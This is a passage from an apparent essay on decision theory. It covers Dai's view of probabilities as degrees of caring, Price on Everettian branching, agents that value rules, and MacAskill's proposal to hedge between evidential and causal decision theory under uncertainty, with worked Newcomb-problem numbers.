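Dai's proposal also suggests a more radical way to extend the values thesis, by treating probabilities as part of what an agent wants. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent has preferences about how a list of programs will run, including every program that might be our universe. If what it wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its preferences can take the form of a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program might run.

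Dai developed this idea in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), which compares four interpretations of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one she is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
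- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much she cares about each.

Dai objects to all four interpretations because the weights seem arbitrary. The weights are supposed to represent total ignorance before the agent has observed anything, but any particular set of weights contains information. For instance, weights that favour short programs, such as AIXI's prior, depend on the choice of computer. Dai leans towards the fourth interpretation because arbitrariness is less of a problem for it than for the others. People don't have to justify caring about one thing more than another in the way they have to justify their beliefs.

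This interpretation is possible because expected utility depends only on the weights multiplied by the utilities. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, a post by another supporter of the view, uses the example of a coin that has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads. On this view, you care nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. If you can bet on heads to win $1 or on tails to win $5, the first bet is worth $0.90 and the second $0.50. You therefore bet on heads, whether the 0.9 measures belief or concern.

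One worry is that this permits wishful thinking. One of Dai's readers asked why he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything works out for him. A commenter on *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* asked whether someone who cares only about universes where God exists has thereby assigned God's existence a probability of 1, and what that would mean if our universe has no God.

Dai answered that people don't choose these weights at will, just as they don't change their utility functions so that everything has infinite utility. He asked whether his reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if a watertight argument showed that all possible worlds are real. If not, the reader must already care more about simple, orderly worlds than about worlds arranged for his benefit. People can still miscalculate what their own weights imply, and Dai thinks wishful thinking is usually a mistake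 of this kind.

His reader thought this was a good point, but added that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it hadn't worked. He took those failures as evidence about which world he was in. Dai's view can partly accommodate this, because anyone deciding with those memories is deciding for the worlds that contain them, so worlds where the wishes came true no longer matter to the decision. But worlds where wishes start to work tomorrow also contain those memories. On Dai's view, the only reason not to plan for those worlds is that you don't care about them much.

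Many people will find that hard to accept, because it seems more natural to say that wishes won't start to work tomorrow. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* acknowledges that the view seems to leave no sense in which people with different beliefs can be wrong, but considers this conclusion avoidable. Supporters can answer that the ordinary view of probability has its own difficulties. *Probabilities are not the right concept* points out that a 10 per cent probability of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world.

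If Dai is right, some apparently metaphysical disputes are about values. On this view, when two metaphysical hypotheses predict the same observations, an agent's prior for them represents how much she cares about the worlds each describes. But Dai's proposal doesn't settle which supposition rule to use. Two people could agree on how much to care about each world and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, because one follows EDT and the other CDT.

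### What a branching world adds

Price argues in a 2008 paper that metaphysics affects what there is to value. He discusses the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The *Born rule* of quantum theory gives each branch a weight. Physicists normally treat these weights as probabilities, but it is unclear what they could be probabilities of if every result occurs.

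David Deutsch and David Wallace argue that a rational person who believes that the world branches should still maximise expected utility, using the Born weights as probabilities. In Hilary Greaves's version, the weights measure how much the person should care about each branch. Wallace describes a similar view, on which an agent has many descendants. When a bet pays off in only one branch, the descendants' interests conflict, and the agent must decide how far to prioritise each one.

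Price replies that rationality can't settle how she should do this, because it doesn't determine preferences. Someone who believes in a single world is uncertain which outcome will be real, whereas a believer in branching thinks they are all real, so she can have preferences about the whole collection, including how good and bad fortune are distributed within it.

Price illustrates this with a story about a shark that bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it. The operation carries small risks, which he would sensibly accept. Then he learns that the clinic will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. He is now much less happy about the operation. It doesn't help to tell him that he is certain to be the one who gets the leg, or that the other ward is in a branch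 with a very low weight.

Here is an invented example with numbers. A quantum gamble brings you 100 units of utility in branches with a total weight of 0.99, and costs you 5,000 in the rest. The weighted sum is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49,

so Deutsch and Wallace would have you accept. If there is only one world, you are taking a 1 per cent risk. If there are many, you know that people just like you *will* lose 5,000 units so that others can gain 100. Price thinks you could reasonably refuse, for the same reason that many people refuse to buy pleasure for some at the price of pain for others. He mentions other principles that a believer in branching might adopt. She might mind unequal good luck less than unequal bad luck, and so buy a lottery ticket to make certain that one descendant wins the jackpot while the rest lose a little. Or she might accept having fewer descendants if their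 lives were better.

Defenders of the Born weights can appeal to the axioms of decision theory, including the axiom that an option is better if it is better for some descendants and worse for none. Price responds with the example of a will in which you can leave $1,000 to each of your seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it worse because it is unjust.

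Price says the extra branches contain more of what people ordinarily care about, such as other people and how their lives go. He admits some analogy with someone who believes in a single world and has similar preferences because they care about probabilities themselves, but he says such preferences would appeal only to a metaphysician.

Two people with the same basic concern for others may choose differently because one believes that more people exist. If the coin in counterfactual mugging is a quantum coin and the Everett interpretation is true, there is someone in the heads branch who may or may not get $10,000. You don't need unusual values to care about her, but you still need a supposition rule that connects your paying with her getting the money.

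### Caring about what isn't real

Price says that decision theory places no limits on what agents care about, except that it must be real. If that is right, someone who believes in a single world can't pay the $100 out of concern for the heads branch. The second version would be open only to people whose metaphysics includes that branch as real.

Elias Schmied makes a similar objection in a footnote to *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. He grants that you could justify FDT's advice by caring about alternate realities without claiming that they exist, and so avoid all three metaphysical claims he discusses. But he calls this a formal trick, because you wouldn't care about something unless you believed, "on a gut level", that it was real in some way.

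Some cases seem to be counterexamples. A mother with one concert ticket and two daughters might toss a coin for it and think it matters that the loser could have won. She appears to care about something that didn't happen. Schmied could answer that she cares about the fairness of the toss, which did happen. To refute him, we would need someone who makes a sacrifice for people in a branch she is sure doesn't exist, and it is hard to think of an example outside decision theory.

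Schmied's objection is weaker as a claim about every possible agent. Dai was describing a program whose designer specifies the list of programs it cares about. The designer could include programs that nobody will ever run, or mathematical structures that don't physically exist. Schmied may be right about human beings but wrong about such an agent. In that case, the second version describes a possible difference in values, but not one that explains why people disagree.

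### Valuing the rule itself

*UDT agents as deontologists* offers another interpretation of the agent who pays $100, in which the agent doesn't have to care about anything unreal. On this view, it cares only about doing the act that a fixed formula ranks highest. The formula includes payments on heads, but the agent treats it as a standard of right action and doesn't have to believe the heads branch is real. The post calls this agent the "ultimate deontologist", after the moral view that some acts are right whatever their consequences.

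Such an agent is content after paying, because it did the right thing and wanted nothing else. The post concludes that nobody can truly mug this agent, because a true mugging would take away something it values, and following its formula always gives it as much utility as it could get. The author offers this as a way of understanding updateless agents, without claiming that it describes what goes on inside them.

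People might have a more familiar value of this sort, such as the loyalty to a past self that Schmied appeals to in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. But people who value loyalty usually value other things too. If loyalty to her earlier plans is worth $150 to someone, she will pay the predictor $100. But she will refuse to pay $200, even if the prize on heads is $1,000,000. UDT recommends paying in that case, because a policy of paying had an expected value of $499,900 before the coin toss. To follow UDT whatever the stakes, she would have to value loyalty above any sum the predictor might ask for.

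A commenter on the post objected that *any* agent could be interpreted in this way. If an agent always takes the first option on offer, we could say that it values taking first options and always gets what it wants. But another commenter pointed out that this agent might still be happy when it got a million dollars, because the process that makes an agent's choices need not be connected to the process that evaluates the results. If the agent is regularly disappointed by the results, we have some reason to say that it wants money and chooses badly.

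The general form of this objection appears in the work of the philosopher John Broome. If the description of an outcome can include anything, it can include the fact that you chose it in a certain way. For any choice, we can then assign a utility of 1 to outcomes that include making that choice and 0 to all others, and the choice will maximise expected utility. This makes the decision theory empty, because it counts every choice as rational. For example, the student who refuses to study is rational because we can say that she values ignoring her influence on the exam.

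Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This would block the student's defence if it is irrational to care about ignoring one's own influence. But the remedy requires a standard for judging which preferences are rational, so someone who accepts it has to give up the second claim of the values thesis, at least as a claim about all desires.

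A supporter who doesn't want to give that up can ask for independent evidence of a value instead. Someone who cares about her twin's money will probably send her twin money when there is no dilemma. Someone who finds two-boxing greedy will leave the $1,000 behind even when she can see into both boxes. But if a one-boxer shows no sign of wanting anything except money in other situations, saying that she has a special value that makes her take one box explains nothing.

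Concern for branches that didn't occur is harder to check, because it can affect her behaviour only when something links her choice to those branches. Even then, a person with this concern may behave the same way as one who simply follows an updateless rule. The version with the digit of pi can distinguish them. Once both have worked out that the digit is even, the person with the concern has no possible branch left to care about and keeps her $100, while the rule-follower still pays if her rule also ignores mathematical discoveries.

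## How should someone act who is unsure which theory to follow?

Many people who know the arguments for EDT and CDT are unsure which to accept, and they may have to act before they make up their minds. If one theory is correct as a matter of fact, this uncertainty is like uncertainty about the weather. You can give each theory a credence and ask how much you would lose by ignoring it if it were correct. If the choice of theory expresses what you care about, there is no such fact to be unsure of, though you may still feel drawn to both theories.

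### Credences in decision theories

Nozick returned to Newcomb's problem in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) after noticing that people's judgements about it change with the size of the prizes. He proposed scoring each act by a weighted sum of its evidential and causal expected utilities. William MacAskill develops the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), and in the paper *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016).

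MacAskill sharpens Nozick's examples by supposing that the predictor never makes a mistake. In the first, the transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box contains a wish that will save a million children if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box. MacAskill thinks you should clearly take only the opaque box. In the second, the transparent box contains a wish that will save a million children, and the opaque box contains another such wish and a stick of gum if the predictor foresaw that you would take only the opaque box. He thinks you should clearly take both boxes in this case.

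EDT recommends taking one box in both cases and CDT recommends taking two, so neither theory supports both judgements. But in the first case a wrong choice loses a million lives according to EDT and a stick of gum according to CDT, and in the second the losses are reversed. MacAskill explains the judgements by proposing that we have some credence in each theory and hedge between them.

His rule is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an act measures how strongly the theory supports it. If c is your credence in EDT, and you put the rest in CDT, the rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

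c × (EDT's score) + (1 − c) × (CDT's score).

In the standard Newcomb problem, one-boxing is $979,000 better by EDT and two-boxing is $1,000 better by CDT. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness when

c × $979,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which holds when c is above 1/980, or about 0.1 per cent. Someone who thinks there is one chance in 500 that EDT is correct should take one box.

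With m dollars in the visible box, the threshold is m/980,000, the same as for the hypothesis that your choices are determined and predicted:

| Visible box | Credence in EDT above which you should take one box |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| $10,000 | 1 per cent |
| $100,000 | 10 per cent |
| $400,000 | 41 per cent |
| $980,000 | None is high enough |

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, use cases like the first and last rows to argue for hedging. When the visible box is empty, CDT is indifferent and EDT strongly favours taking one box, so you have nothing to lose by taking one box. When it contains $980,000, EDT is indifferent, so you have nothing to lose by taking both boxes. Each choice seems obvious to someone with some credence in both theories, but neither theory alone recommends both choices.

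### What the hedging explains

Hedging might also explain why each theory seems to have a decisive counterexample. The counterexample to CDT is the Psychopath Button, a case published by Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is almost certain that he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT recommends pressing it, which most people think is a mistake. The counterexample to EDT is the smoking lesion.

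MacAskill compares the stakes for EDT with the stakes for CDT in each problem, based on the risks he would find acceptable. He puts the ratio at about 10 to 1 for smoking, 99 to 1 for Newcomb's problem, and higher for the button. (His Newcomb ratio is lower than 979 to 1 because he values a certain $1,000 about as much as a 1 per cent chance of $1,000,000.) With these ratios, someone with a 5 per cent credence in EDT would smoke, take one box and leave the button alone.

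MacAskill concludes that the usual examples make EDT look better than it is. To balance the stakes, he puts $10 in the visible box and has a perfect predictor offer $20 in the opaque one, so that each theory favours its own choice by $10. He used to be a committed one-boxer, but here he feels almost no inclination to take one box. He begins to feel inclined to when the possible prize is about twenty times the visible sum, which is where his rule would have someone with a 5 per cent credence in EDT switch. So he can think that CDT is probably correct and still take one box in the standard problem.

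These judgements may have another explanation. Schmidtz and Wright think that if you can't rule out that your choice influences the prediction, you have a reason to take one box. You don't need any credence in EDT for this. At the usual prizes, CDT itself recommends one-boxing if you have more than about a 0.1 per cent credence that your choice influences the contents of the box with 99 per cent reliability.

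MacAskill replies that he would still take one box in the first wish case if ten thousand children's lives replaced the gum. But then CDT would also recommend taking one box, given a credence of just over 1 per cent in a perfectly reliable influence. It is hard to be sure that a suspicion that small doesn't affect our intuitions about such a strange case.

### Credence or legitimate force

Nozick's formula looks the same as MacAskill's, but Nozick did not want the weights to be credences. He called them "measures of the legitimate force of each principle", so for him both principles are partly right. MacAskill objects that this explains neither the size of the weights nor the decision to add the two scores. If the weights are credences, the formula is an ordinary expected value.

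The two views describe some choices differently. Suppose you face both wish problems at once. EDT recommends taking only the two opaque boxes, and CDT recommends taking all four. If you divide your credence equally between the theories, you should take the opaque boxes and the visible wish, but leave the visible gum. By either theory, this is worse than the best act by only a stick of gum, whereas following the wrong theory in both problems could lose a million lives.

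On Nozick's view, leaving the gum and taking the wish is the correct choice. MacAskill's hedger makes the same choice knowing that the correct first-order theory, whichever it is, recommends something else. MacAskill thinks this better describes someone who is unsure, and compares the hedger to a doctor who gives the safe drug despite knowing that one of two riskier drugs would work slightly better.

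### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and Vallinder's paper applies hedging to an altruist's choice in Newcomb's problem. The visible box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box contains ten doses if a 99 per cent reliable predictor expected the altruist to take it alone. One-boxing saves 8.8 more lives on average than two-boxing according to EDT, while two-boxing saves one more according to CDT. Hedging therefore favours one-boxing only if the altruist's credence in EDT is above about 10 per cent, so someone with a 1 per cent credence should take both boxes.

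This calculation ignores everyone else who may face such a choice. The universe is probably very large, and some people in it, or in the distant future, will think about these problems much as you do. Your choice is evidence about theirs. If you are an altruist, you care about their patients as well as yours, so EDT counts the lives they save as a reason for your choice. CDT does not, because your choice has no influence on theirs. The existence of these people therefore raises the stakes for EDT but not for CDT.

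At a 1 per cent credence in EDT, the stakes for EDT have to be 11.25 times larger for one-boxing to be the better choice. If your taking one box raises the probability that each other person facing the same choice does so by one percentage point, about 1,025 such people are enough to raise the stakes that much. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. They conclude that an altruist should typically act as EDT recommends even if she is much more confident in CDT. The same argument favours FDT over CDT.

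The argument doesn't apply to someone who wants only money for herself, since strangers' boxes are worth nothing to her. It also depends on whether the correlations raise or lower the stakes for EDT. In one of the paper's examples, you choose between boxes of money for charity, with $10,000 in the visible one and possibly $20,000 in the other. Your evil twin faces the same choice with sums half as large, chooses as you do, and gives his winnings to an organisation that cancels your donations dollar for dollar. This reduces the stakes for EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while those for CDT stay at $10,000. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, because a choice correlated with one person's is probably correlated with many others'. If most of those people tend to do the opposite of what you do, EDT itself recommends taking both boxes, so the hedger still follows EDT.

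An infinite universe causes more trouble because it would contain infinitely many copies of you, and they would save infinitely many lives in total whatever you did. The paper avoids this problem by comparing the expected value of each act in larger and larger regions centred on you. If one act is better in every region above a certain size, it counts as better overall. But this method can rank one world above another merely because people are in different places, even if both worlds contain the same people at the same levels of welfare. Anyone who finds this unacceptable may have to say that many infinite worlds are incomparable, and then the wager may not work.

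MacAskill and colleagues also leave open whether anyone should hedge between decision theories at all. Their conclusion is about what follows if we should.

### A common scale

The formula adds EDT's score to CDT's, which makes sense only if the scores are in the same units. This requirement is a serious problem in ethics. For example, it is hard to say whether pushing one person off a bridge to save five is more wrong on one moral theory than refusing to push him is on another.

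MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier here because EDT and CDT can use the same utilities and differ only in the probabilities they multiply those utilities by. A life saved can therefore count equally in both.

A critic might say that this scale unfairly favours EDT, since correlated people then raise the stakes for EDT alone. The paper's reply is the evil twin, who lowers the stakes for EDT on the same scale. But we could instead rescale each theory's scores so that the gap between its best and worst acts is always 1. With two acts, the threshold would then be 50 per cent whatever the boxes contained, and someone with a credence of 0.51 in CDT would risk a million lives for a stick of gum. That seems absurd, though in judging it so we already assume that we can compare the lives at stake for one theory with the gum at stake for the other.

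Jennifer Rose Carr proposes avoiding such comparisons in ethics by dividing credence among smaller normative hypotheses instead of whole theories. A reply to her, *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, argues that the comparisons still need justification under her method.

### Rules for choosing rules

The rule for weighing decision theories tells people how to choose when they are uncertain, so it is a decision theory too. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) calls such a theory a rival to the theories it weighs, "not merely a neutral arbiter between them".

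*The Evidentialist's Wager* shows why this matters. Suppose that before you choose between the boxes of medicine, you can pay $5 for a book from the distant future that proves which theory is correct. It seems reckless not to buy it. Yet EDT and CDT each recommend keeping the $5 and choosing immediately, though EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both.

Expected choiceworthiness doesn't recommend buying the book either. If you will follow the book's advice, buying it means paying $5 for a gamble between taking one box and taking two, and a gamble can't score higher than the better of its two results. Russell finds the same problem in a case about attitudes to risk. One could fix this by using each theory's score only for the possibility that the theory is correct. Buying the book then scores well, because you will take one box if EDT is correct and both if CDT is. But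 Russell also shows that always preferring to learn normative truths is inconsistent with always preferring to learn ordinary ones.

You could also be unsure about the weighing rule. Perhaps you should follow the theory you find most probable instead of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. To choose between these two rules you need a further rule, which you might also doubt, and so on.

The weighing rule itself has a causal and an evidential version. In an example from MacAskill's thesis, Sophie can save a million people by taking the visible box and perhaps two million by taking the opaque one. She is almost certain that the opaque box is full, but taking both would be strong evidence that it is empty. Measured in millions of lives, one-boxing scores 2 under either theory, while two-boxing scores 1 under EDT and 3 under CDT. Her credence in EDT is 0.51, but she treats the choices of people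 like her in such problems as evidence about which theory is correct, so if she took both boxes, her credence in EDT would fall to 0.4.

- The causal version uses her present credence. Two-boxing scores 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, so she takes one box.
- The evidential version uses the credence she would have after choosing. Two-boxing scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so she takes both, and can expect to save fewer people.

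MacAskill thinks this weakens the argument that evidential reasoning makes people richer.

He has two replies to the regress. First, ordinary decision theory accounts for some kinds of uncertainty and ignores others, so if stopping somewhere is arbitrary, the objection counts against every decision theory. Second, in practice a person may reach a level where all the rules she takes seriously recommend the same act. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, works out conditions under which the regress is harmless.

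The conditions don't always hold. MacAskill constructs a case in which a person divides her credence between a risk-neutral rule and a risk-averse one at every level. The risk-neutral calculation favours one act and the risk-averse calculation favours the other. When she weighs these results at the next level, each calculation favours the opposite act, and the reversals continue without end. MacAskill accepts that in such a case there is no fact about which act is most rational.

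### When a small credence decides everything

If the prize in the opaque box is $1 billion instead of $1 million, a credence in EDT of about one in a million is enough to favour one-boxing. In an infinite universe, on the method of growing regions, the wager works for any credence in EDT above zero, so even someone nearly certain that EDT is false would have to follow it.

The objection extends to theories that nobody defends. A theory could give putting on a green hat the same value as saving everyone who will ever live. If its stakes are large enough, even a tiny credence in this theory would mean that you should put on a green hat.

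Defenders can reply that ordinary expected utility has the same difficulty with small chances of enormous outcomes, and that the same remedies are available, such as limiting how large utilities can be. If the theories share a scale, this also limits the stakes on any theory. MacAskill thinks that a bad theory with a small credence will determine what someone should do only in unusual cases, and that anyone unlucky enough to find such a theory plausible should take it into account. But the wager is supposed to apply "across a wide variety of decision contexts", so he can't dismiss its consequences as unusual.

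The alternative is to follow the theory you think most likely, without hedging. This prevents theories with small credences from determining the choice, but someone with a credence of 0.51 in CDT would again take the stick of gum and pass up the wish.

### If the choice expresses a value

On the values reading, you might still be unsure what you care about. In that case, the fact to find out is about you. You could let c be your credence that you would endorse the evidential standard on reflection, and use the same formula.

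The evidence for c would be different, though. *The Evidentialist's Wager* starts from the observation that intelligent, well-informed people disagree, so nobody should be nearly certain of CDT. That is a good reason for modesty about a fact, but other people's choices tell you little about what you value. You would learn more by imagining the boxes with $10 and $20. If you have thought about many such cases and never felt drawn to one-boxing, you can give EDT no weight without being overconfident. You would then take the gum in the first wish case without ignoring a risk of being wrong.

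Someone might instead be sure that she cares both about choosing acts that are good news and about choosing acts with good effects. Nozick's weights fit this person better than MacAskill's credences do. Each weight depends on how much she cares about that standard. We can find the weights by varying the visible sum. If she switches to two-boxing when the sum reaches $196,000, her weight on the evidential standard is 0.2.

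In most problems she will act just like someone with a credence of 0.2 in EDT. MacAskill notes that in ethics, a person who is unsure whether knowledge matters as well as wellbeing similarly resembles a person who values both. But the uncertain person has a reason to buy the book from the future, while the person with two concerns would learn nothing from it about how to weigh them.

She also doesn't have to let her evidential concern grow in proportion to the number of people involved. She may give it some weight when she thinks about her own patients and hardly any more when she hears about a thousand strangers whose choices resemble hers. Someone who hedges can't choose this weight, because EDT, if correct, determines how much those strangers count.

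Bargaining is another way to handle two concerns. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a proposal by Nick Bostrom and others to treat competing moral theories like delegates in a parliament. The idea can be adapted to two concerns within one person. Suppose you will face two Newcomb problems, with $1,000 in the visible box in the first and $400,000 in the second. The table shows how far each plan is above the plan that scores lowest by the same standard:

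| Plan | Evidential gain | Causal gain |
|---|---|---|
| One box both times | $1,559,000 | $0 |
| One box, then both boxes | $979,000 | $400,000 |
| Both boxes, then one box | $580,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes both times | $0 | $401,000 |

If you weigh the two concerns equally, you take one box both times, since that plan has the largest total. You could instead treat the choice as a bargain between the concerns. If you would toss a coin without an agreement to decide which concern governs both choices, the expected value would be $779,500 by the evidential concern and $200,500 by the causal concern. The only plan in the table that improves on both figures is to take one box in the first problem and both boxes in the second, so that is the agreement. A hedger would choose this plan only if her credence in EDT were between 0.1 and 41 per cent.

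You could also choose one standard and use it in both problems, which requires no weights or common scale. If you believe there is a correct theory, this means relying entirely on the one you favour, which may be wrong. If the choice is a matter of value, there is no such risk. But if you have both concerns, you give up something you care about each time you ignore one of them.

Some people are also unsure whether choosing a decision theory is a matter of fact or of value. If it is a matter of value, their choices still matter to them even though no fact settles which theory is correct. This defeats the argument that they should act as if there were such a fact because nothing is at stake otherwise. MacAskill rejects a similar argument by Jacob Ross because it ignores the possibility that nothing matters morally.

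For example, suppose you have a credence of one half that there is a fact about which decision theory is correct. If there is, you think it has a 1 per cent chance of favouring EDT. If there isn't, you care only about the effects of your acts. If a dollar counts equally in each case, EDT gets a weight of 0.5 per cent. That is enough to favour taking one box when the visible box contains $1,000. But if it contains $8,000, the threshold is about 0.8 per cent, so you should take both boxes. Someone who has the same 1 per cent credence in EDT but is certain that there is a fact should take only one.
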